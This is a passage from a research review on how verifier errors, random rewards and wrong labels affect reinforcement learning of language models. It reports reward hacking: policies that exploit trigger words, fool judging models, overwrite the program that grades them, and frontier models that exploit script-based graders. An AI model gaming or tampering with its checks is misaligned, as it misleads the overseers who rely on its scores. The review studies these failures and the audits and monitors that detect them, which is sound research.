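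The trigger must also earn reward reliably enough to rival correct answers. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" checker accept the word only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the policies stopped using the trigger and training was close to normal.

Some verifier errors are hard for a policy to exploit. A checker that accepted any output within a certain range of lengths usually only delayed learning, because the policies couldn't control their output length well. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, which is close to the length outputs reach in training without verifier errors. The weak test suites in Zhang's experiment were even harder to exploit because the mistakes they accepted had nothing in common.

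A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore at best a rough guide to how well training will go. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judging models with an accuracy of 92 per cent or more improved a policy, while those at 81 per cent or less left it worse than it started. If a judge with 81 per cent accuracy makes both kinds of error at the same rate, its $J$ is 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed the policy's learning. A verifier's error rates can also change as the policy gets stronger. In another study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of the wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one.

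### Why published results disagree

Some papers conclude that reinforcement learning tolerates a very inaccurate verifier, while others conclude that wrong labels ruin training. They disagree mostly because they study different kinds of error.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They reversed every test result for all 16 outputs on a random fraction of prompts, choosing again each time a prompt came up. Without reversals, the average reward late in training was 0.890. Reversing the results for up to 20 per cent of prompts lowered it by less than 0.01, 30 per cent by 0.020 and 40 per cent by 0.084. The true losses could be larger, since the 95 per cent confidence interval at 20 per cent runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

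Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It turns rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, 1, which gives every output exactly the opposite advantage. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A+\varepsilon(-A)=(1-2\varepsilon)A$$

which is the clean advantage multiplied by $J$. The policy meets the same prompt again later, usually with the right signs, and the good updates outweigh the bad.

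Errors on single outputs or single tests are worse than errors on whole groups, even at the same rate. At 10 per cent, they lowered the final reward by 2 to 3 points, compared with 0.1 for whole groups, although Plesner and colleagues ran the single-output and single-test settings only twice each. One reason is that errors on single outputs shrink the advantage gap more, because they also increase the spread that GRPO divides by. For pass-or-fail rewards and a policy that is wrong one time in ten, 10 per cent errors leave an average gap of 2.67 if they reverse whole groups and 2.08 if they reverse outputs separately. So $J$ is not a complete summary, even for random errors.

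Part of the robustness at high error rates may also have come from formatting. The reward included a penalty for leaving out a code block, and the errors did not affect that penalty. Early in training, many outputs reached the length limit before getting to their code.

Gupta and Joshi report similar findings from Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on 500 problems from MATH, compared with 75.9 per cent when no rewards were reversed. With half of the questions reversed, where $J=0$, it learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed. The theory predicts slow learning in that case, where $J=0.4$, rather than collapse, and nobody has explained the difference.

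Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that randomly flipped rewards don't resemble errors in practice, where the same faulty label leads to the same verdict every time. (This is a different Zhu from the one who led the study of cheap and expert raters.) Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers from the model they were about to train, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier experiments like this had suggested that completely wrong labels did little harm, but about a sixth of those supposedly wrong labels were right. They removed these, leaving 12,769 problems.

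A policy trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH problems than one trained on clean labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. That was no better than rewarding the policy just for putting its answer in a box. Because the wrong labels were mistakes the model tended to make anyway, it earned more than twice as much reward as on clean data. The drop in score, averaged over the benchmarks, grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent. Labels that were random whole numbers did more damage and left the policy well below the untrained model.

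$J$ gives the wrong prediction here too, in the other direction. On a problem with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong one, so $J$ is negative. A policy trained only on such problems should therefore have collapsed, but it did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem and worse with several. This is probably because the wrong answers to thousands of problems, like the mistakes that Zhang's test suites accepted, have no common trigger.

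The two results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues report a loss of 3.8 points with 40 per cent of rewards reversed and call that robust, while Zhu and Kang report losses of 3.1 to 7.3 points with half of the labels wrong and call that destructive. Their models and training methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The two kinds of error do differ, because random reversals partly cancel out if training goes on for long enough, while wrong labels never do.

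Human labelling errors seem to be at least as harmful. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found 372 of them faulty. They corrected these by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected examples.

### False positives or false negatives

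Developers who can reduce only one kind of error would like to know which is worse. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to prioritize precision, which means avoiding false positives. But Plesner and colleagues say in the latest version of their paper that their experiments can't settle the question.

One experiment varied the two error rates separately. For each group, the software randomly chose whether to fail every test that should have passed and, separately, whether to pass every test that should have failed. If only one of these happened, all the rewards in the group were equal and the group produced no update. If both happened, the advantages were reversed. Swapping the two rates wouldn't change how often either outcome occurred, so the experiment couldn't have detected that one type of error was worse.

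The other evidence comes from two judging models that predicted test results instead of running the tests. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a reward of 0.871, while the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined. Both judges recognised more than 90 per cent of the passes, but the smaller one had lower precision. This is weak evidence that precision made the difference, because the researchers measured each judge on the outputs of its own policy, and precision falls automatically when a policy produces fewer correct outputs. Each judge also had only one training run.

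The best evidence that false positives are worse than false negatives comes from Egashira and colleagues' experiments with systematic errors. False negatives that the policy could avoid did little harm, while false positives that it could exploit stopped or reversed its progress.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows their rates, the average effect is easy to undo. The verifier's average reward is FPR for a wrong output and FPR + $J$ for a right one, so the corrected reward

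$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

averages 0 for wrong outputs and 1 for right ones. With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, an accepted output gets $0.9/0.7\approx1.29$ and a rejected one $-0.1/0.7\approx-0.14$.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that correcting the reward is enough to recover the clean gradient if the algorithm doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. Ordinary GRPO does divide by the spread, which the verifier's errors also change, so it needs a further adjustment. This adjustment can be calculated from the verifier's acceptance rate. In the worked example the rate was 0.45, which implies that a share $(0.8-0.45)/0.7=0.5$ of the outputs is wrong and that the clean spread would have been 0.5.

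If all prompts have the same $J$, dividing by it does little more than lengthen each step, which is why Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction should matter more with a KL penalty, because it restores the balance between the reward and the penalty and so raises the accuracy at which training settles. It also amplifies noise, multiplying every random fluctuation by ten when $J=0.1$.

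Cai and colleagues (2025) also proposed a version that needs only the false negative rate (FNR), according to Gupta and Joshi. One way is to score an accepted output FNR and a rejected one FNR − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right outputs then average $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and wrong ones average −0.7. As long as $J$ is positive, training on average penalises wrong outputs and neither rewards nor penalises right ones, whatever the false positive rate. Developers can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10 per cent of the rejected answers to a second verifier.

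The corrections help when the errors roughly fit the assumptions. With a checker that rejected certain formats, training with Cai and colleagues' method gave a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the method scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Some of this improvement may reflect how the uncorrected policies were trained. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out GRPO's clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points.

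Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' correction on a dataset with half of its labels wrong. Even when given the true error rates, it did no better than plain GRPO. Four other variants of the algorithm, some of them designed for stability, didn't help consistently either. On the faulty database queries, the corrected runs stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points below training on clean data. A single error rate for the whole dataset doesn't identify which problems have the wrong answer, and the algorithm needed to treat only those problems differently.

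Nobody has tested these corrections against an exploitable false positive, but they are unlikely to work. The error rate is low at the start of training, so there is little to correct. Once the policy has learned to exploit the false positive, the false positive rate is close to 1 and $J$ is close to zero, so dividing by $J$ mostly magnifies noise.

Occasional access to the right verdict is more useful. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the perfect one on every tenth step, runs that would have reached a plateau were only delayed. With the "python" checker, the policy still collapsed unless they used the perfect checker at least every second step. In most of the rescued runs, the policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no learning signal, so all further progress came from the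 steps with the perfect checker.

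## What the theory leaves out of real training

A reward decided by a coin toss accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so its Youden's index is zero. By Rad and colleagues' equation, training on it should push the policy in neither direction. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such a reward, and its accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

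### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO under several rewards, starting from an accuracy of 49.4 per cent.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The commonest of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
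| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with any reward except the correct one changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

GRPO reinforces the outputs that are randomly rewarded and penalises the rest. If most outputs are right, most of both groups are right, so the correctness of the rewarded outputs doesn't explain why random rewards help.

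Shao and colleagues found that the model wrote Python in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the result. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the rest 28.0 per cent. Random rewards eventually raised the share with Python to 95.6 per cent. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points of accuracy, nearly half of the actual gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python added 15.0 points.

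Rewarding any output that contained the word "python" also helped this model. The same checker flaw ruined Egashira and colleagues' two models on sums, where writing Python made their answers worse. A trigger's conditional advantage can therefore be positive for one model and task and negative for another.

### Why noise might teach anything

If a reward $r$ is independent of the output, the average update is zero:

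$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]=0$$

The second factor is zero for every policy, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this fact to test training methods. With random rewards, RLOO and the regression-based method REBEL left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. When two options were equally good, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

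Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to GRPO's clipping. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, if a token starts with a probability of 0.01, the objective gives no further benefit for raising it above 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Lucky rewards can therefore push common tokens further than rare ones, which strengthens habits the model already has. When they switched clipping off in three ways, the gain disappeared over 650 steps. Performance in other unclipped runs rose or fell by chance.

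Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. (This Chen led neither *xVerify* nor *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*.) Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence that clipping has little effect than it looks, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages out over many updates, while a small but consistent bias adds up.

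**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If $n_c$ of $G$ outputs are right, random rewards deprive the right ones of an expected total of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in advantage, before the division by the spread. In a group of 16, that is 4 if half of the outputs are right and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which helps explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less during this training.

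But the formula doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. It gives the same 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 outputs are right, and in every case the expected loss equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong outputs. Their experiments support their account better than the formula does. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training, which was run without clipping, broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain.

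**Memorised tests.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the MATH-500 benchmark. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a benchmark released after Qwen2.5. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

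Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards raised its accuracy steadily, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that memory, rather than mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains. However, the model's accuracy on this arithmetic falls as the expressions get longer, so Chen and colleagues' account might predict the same result.

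Some of the gain had little to do with mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results.

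### Random rewards on problems nobody has seen

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, have since found large gains without any memorised test. (This is a different Mao from the one who led the WebShop study.) They used synthetic arithmetic problems and copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training, including one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after its developers switched to a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data.

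| Copy of OLMo-2 | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of the better data | 13.5 | – | 26.8 |

To separate the effect of the model from that of its outputs, Mao and colleagues also trained the two later copies on identical stored outputs with identical random rewards, 16 times each. On outputs from the latest copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the other gained 2.9. On outputs from the other copy, the latest copy gained 4.5 points and the other gained 0.6. Both copies trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't explain the difference in their gains.

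The gains from random rewards are erratic. The mean gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Over twelve copies from the later stage of training, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 for only three. A policy that starts at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so even random changes could produce a positive average. A developer also needs correct answers to identify the runs that improved, and with those answers has no reason to train on random rewards.

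Mao and colleagues suggest that the model already has the skill and that training makes it easier to use, though they say the model may only learn a more reliable way of producing answers. No explanation covers all of these experiments. The low starting scores and the memorised problems probably explain much of the original result with Qwen, but they can't explain OLMo's gains on synthetic problems.

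The dispute affects the interpretation of many other experiments, because a large gain on a Qwen model may be weak evidence about the reward. When Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 40 per cent of the rewards reversed, its score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6 per cent on that benchmark before training, so more than half of the rise may reflect the way the model presented its answers. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* advises researchers to test several families of models and to include a run with spurious rewards for comparison. Zhu and Kang made such a comparison in their study of wrong labels, using a reward for boxed answers.

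### Answers the model almost never gives

A correct reward can also fail because the policy hardly ever earns it, as with the film quotation that the smaller Qwen model never learned. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how severe this limit can be. In their model, each prompt has exactly one right response, which is $N$ tokens long with $k$ options for each token, and the reward is 1 only for the complete response. If the base model produces the right response with probability $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient can raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ after a number of reward checks of order

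$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones.

For $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bracket is 200. If the base model does no better than guessing, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, so with 10 options per token and 20 tokens, $1/\alpha$ is $10^{20}$. The number is this large because the outcome reward gives no signal until every token is correct. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no training method based only on outcome rewards can avoid this kind of growth.

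A process reward that checks each token as the policy writes it removes the exponential growth. The number of checks then grows with $N$ and at worst with $k$, so the corresponding figure is about $10\times20=200$. But the proof assumes that these checks are always right. Policies have learned to exploit real process reward models, so developers may have to accept a less reliable proxy to avoid the exponential growth.

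The theorem leaves out some ways that real training can get around its limit. It assumes frozen features, and real problems usually have many right outputs. A prompt can also become solvable through practice on other prompts or through partial credit, as Sun and colleagues showed with puzzles. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite evidence both for and against the idea that outcome rewards extend what real language models can do. In one study, researchers matched or beat reinforcement learning just by sampling from the base model in a way that favoured its more likely outputs.

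### A ground truth that is another model

Shang and colleagues note that ground truth rewards are rarely available, and most RLHF experiments replace them with a second reward model, as theirs did with ArmoRM. This hides any error that the proxy shares with the second model. If both overrate bulleted lists, a policy that adds lists to every answer raises both scores, and the experiment shows an improvement even if readers don't like the answers better.

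Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the stand-in, a "gold" judge, failed. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, but they had learned to write outputs that fooled it. One won 89.6 per cent of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that also relies on a judging model.

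Researchers can avoid this problem by using tasks that a program can check exactly, such as Egashira and colleagues' sums or the number puzzles in *Countdown-Code*. But these are the tasks where developers least need a proxy, and the findings may not apply to medical advice or essays.

### Verifiers whose errors change

The equation for random errors treats the verifier's error rates as constants. But the verifier without reference answers that Gupta and Joshi describe caught 68 per cent of a weak model's errors and only 17 per cent of a strong model's. If it had accepted 95 per cent of right outputs from both, its Youden's index would have been 0.63 for the weak model and 0.12 for the strong one. The same verifier rejected 49.0 per cent of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest, so right answers would go unrewarded more often where the policy had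 most left to learn. The study compared different models outside reinforcement learning. For verifiers that have reference answers, it is still a hypothesis that one policy's progress produces the same change.

The evidence from training is clearer when the reward comes from the policy itself, as in majority voting, where the most common answer in a group serves as the reference. Suppose the right answer is 12 and four outputs give 7, 7, 9 and 15. The reference is 7, so the two 7s are wrongly rewarded, but 9 and 15 correctly earn nothing. In one study, only 37 per cent of the references were right at the start, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Training makes the policy's answers more alike, so when the reference is wrong, more of the wrong answers match it and are rewarded. In another study's run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps,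 while the reward kept rising.

An exploit can also disappear and return. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The policies' first attempts failed and they went back to solving the task, but later attempts succeeded, especially when the policies earned little reward from solving it. By the end, one policy cheated in 99.9 per cent of its outputs and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems. A developer who checked it after the early attempts stopped could have concluded that the problem was over.

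### Many prompts, mixed rewards and long tasks

Shang and colleagues' proofs assume fixed features, exact gradients and a single prompt, with rewards only for complete outputs. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu relax some of these conditions by allowing many prompts and sampled outputs. The results of Skalse and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues cover agents that act over many steps, but they compare policies and don't describe how training moves from one policy to another.

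In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi called the lack of theory the largest gap in research on verifiers. An equation describes random errors under GRPO, but there is no equivalent for exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage comes closest, but it covers only triggers that a developer already suspects.

A small example shows what a theory of single prompts can miss. Suppose a policy opens half of its answers with a compliment, and one trainable parameter sets this frequency for all prompts. In a training batch, 90 per cent of the prompts are chat, where a reward model scores answers with a compliment 0.1 higher and the outputs are otherwise equal. The other 10 per cent are mathematics, where the compliment lowers the pass rate from 60 to 40 per cent.

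| | Push from chat | Push from mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Without dividing by the spread | $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ | $0.1\times(-0.2)=-0.02$ |
| With GRPO's division | $0.9\times0.1/0.05=1.8$ | $0.1\times(-0.2)/0.5=-0.04$ |

Chat outweighs mathematics by 4.5 to 1 without the division and by 45 to 1 with it. The policy learns to give compliments everywhere, including on the mathematics problems where they do harm. Goblin mentions in OpenAI's models spread in a similar way from one personality to other modes, and the cheating in *Countdown-Code* carried over to ordinary programming problems.

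Long tasks add another difficulty because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it receives any reward. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a policy to measure the effect of verifier errors on such tasks. The SWE-Gym and WebShop experiments have begun to do this. Most other evidence comes from audits, such as one in which 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent.

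A sound theorem can predict the wrong result when training doesn't meet its assumptions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, in ideal conditions, training a reward model and then a policy gives the same result as training the policy directly on the preference comparisons. The proof requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences. The researchers tested this on a summarising task with Pythia-1.4B, using the same comparisons, starting model and loss for both methods. GPT-4o preferred the directly trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 49.7 per cent of the time, or 52.2 per cent after twice as much direct training. The figure was 56.1 per cent when training used a reward model to rank fresh outputs from the policy.

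Their experiments best support the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge summaries from fewer comparisons. If so, a proxy can be valuable because it is simple to learn, a property that neither ranking accuracy nor reward variance measures.

### Evidence from one family of models

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from one random seed, or from one policy paired with one judge. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

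The choice of model matters, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reacted very differently to random errors and to the cheating examples in *Countdown-Code*. Shao and colleagues retried two published methods on ten models. One method trains on majority votes and the other on a single example. Both improved Qwen models but rarely improved the others.

Qwen2.5-Math is already familiar with MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so any result from testing it on them is in doubt. Using small policies may also make some reward errors look safer than they are. Huang and colleagues suspected this when their policy failed to find a flaw in its judge.

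### What developers do instead

In their 2026 reports, Chang et al. and NVIDIA describe using verifiable rewards before the learned reward model as a precaution. Chang et al. and OpenAI also reported that year that they had each withdrawn a reward after the policy learned a bad habit from it.

Audits before training are often cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that one automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another project, stricter graders cut agents' exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering their success at the task. But an audit can only remove the errors it finds, and the policy's outputs will change during training, so they may later exploit errors the audit missed.

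For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and recording a more trustworthy score alongside the training reward. A widening gap between the two is a warning sign that doesn't appear in the reward curve alone. Automated monitors can also help. In the experiment that added known biases to a rubric's judge, an auditing agent flagged all six exploited runs without seeing the judge. Monitors are less dependable on code. One detector improved when it compared ten attempts at once, but it still missed most cheats that it could recognise only by understanding what the program was meant to do.

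Developers can also save copies of the policy during training and keep the one with the best held-out score. Choosing among a few dozen copies optimizes the held-out score much less than thousands of updates optimize the reward, so the chosen copy is less likely to owe its score to errors in the measure. This method would have helped Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy under the weak judge. But it works only if some score falls when the outputs get worse, which didn't happen with OpenAI's goblins or its sycophantic update.
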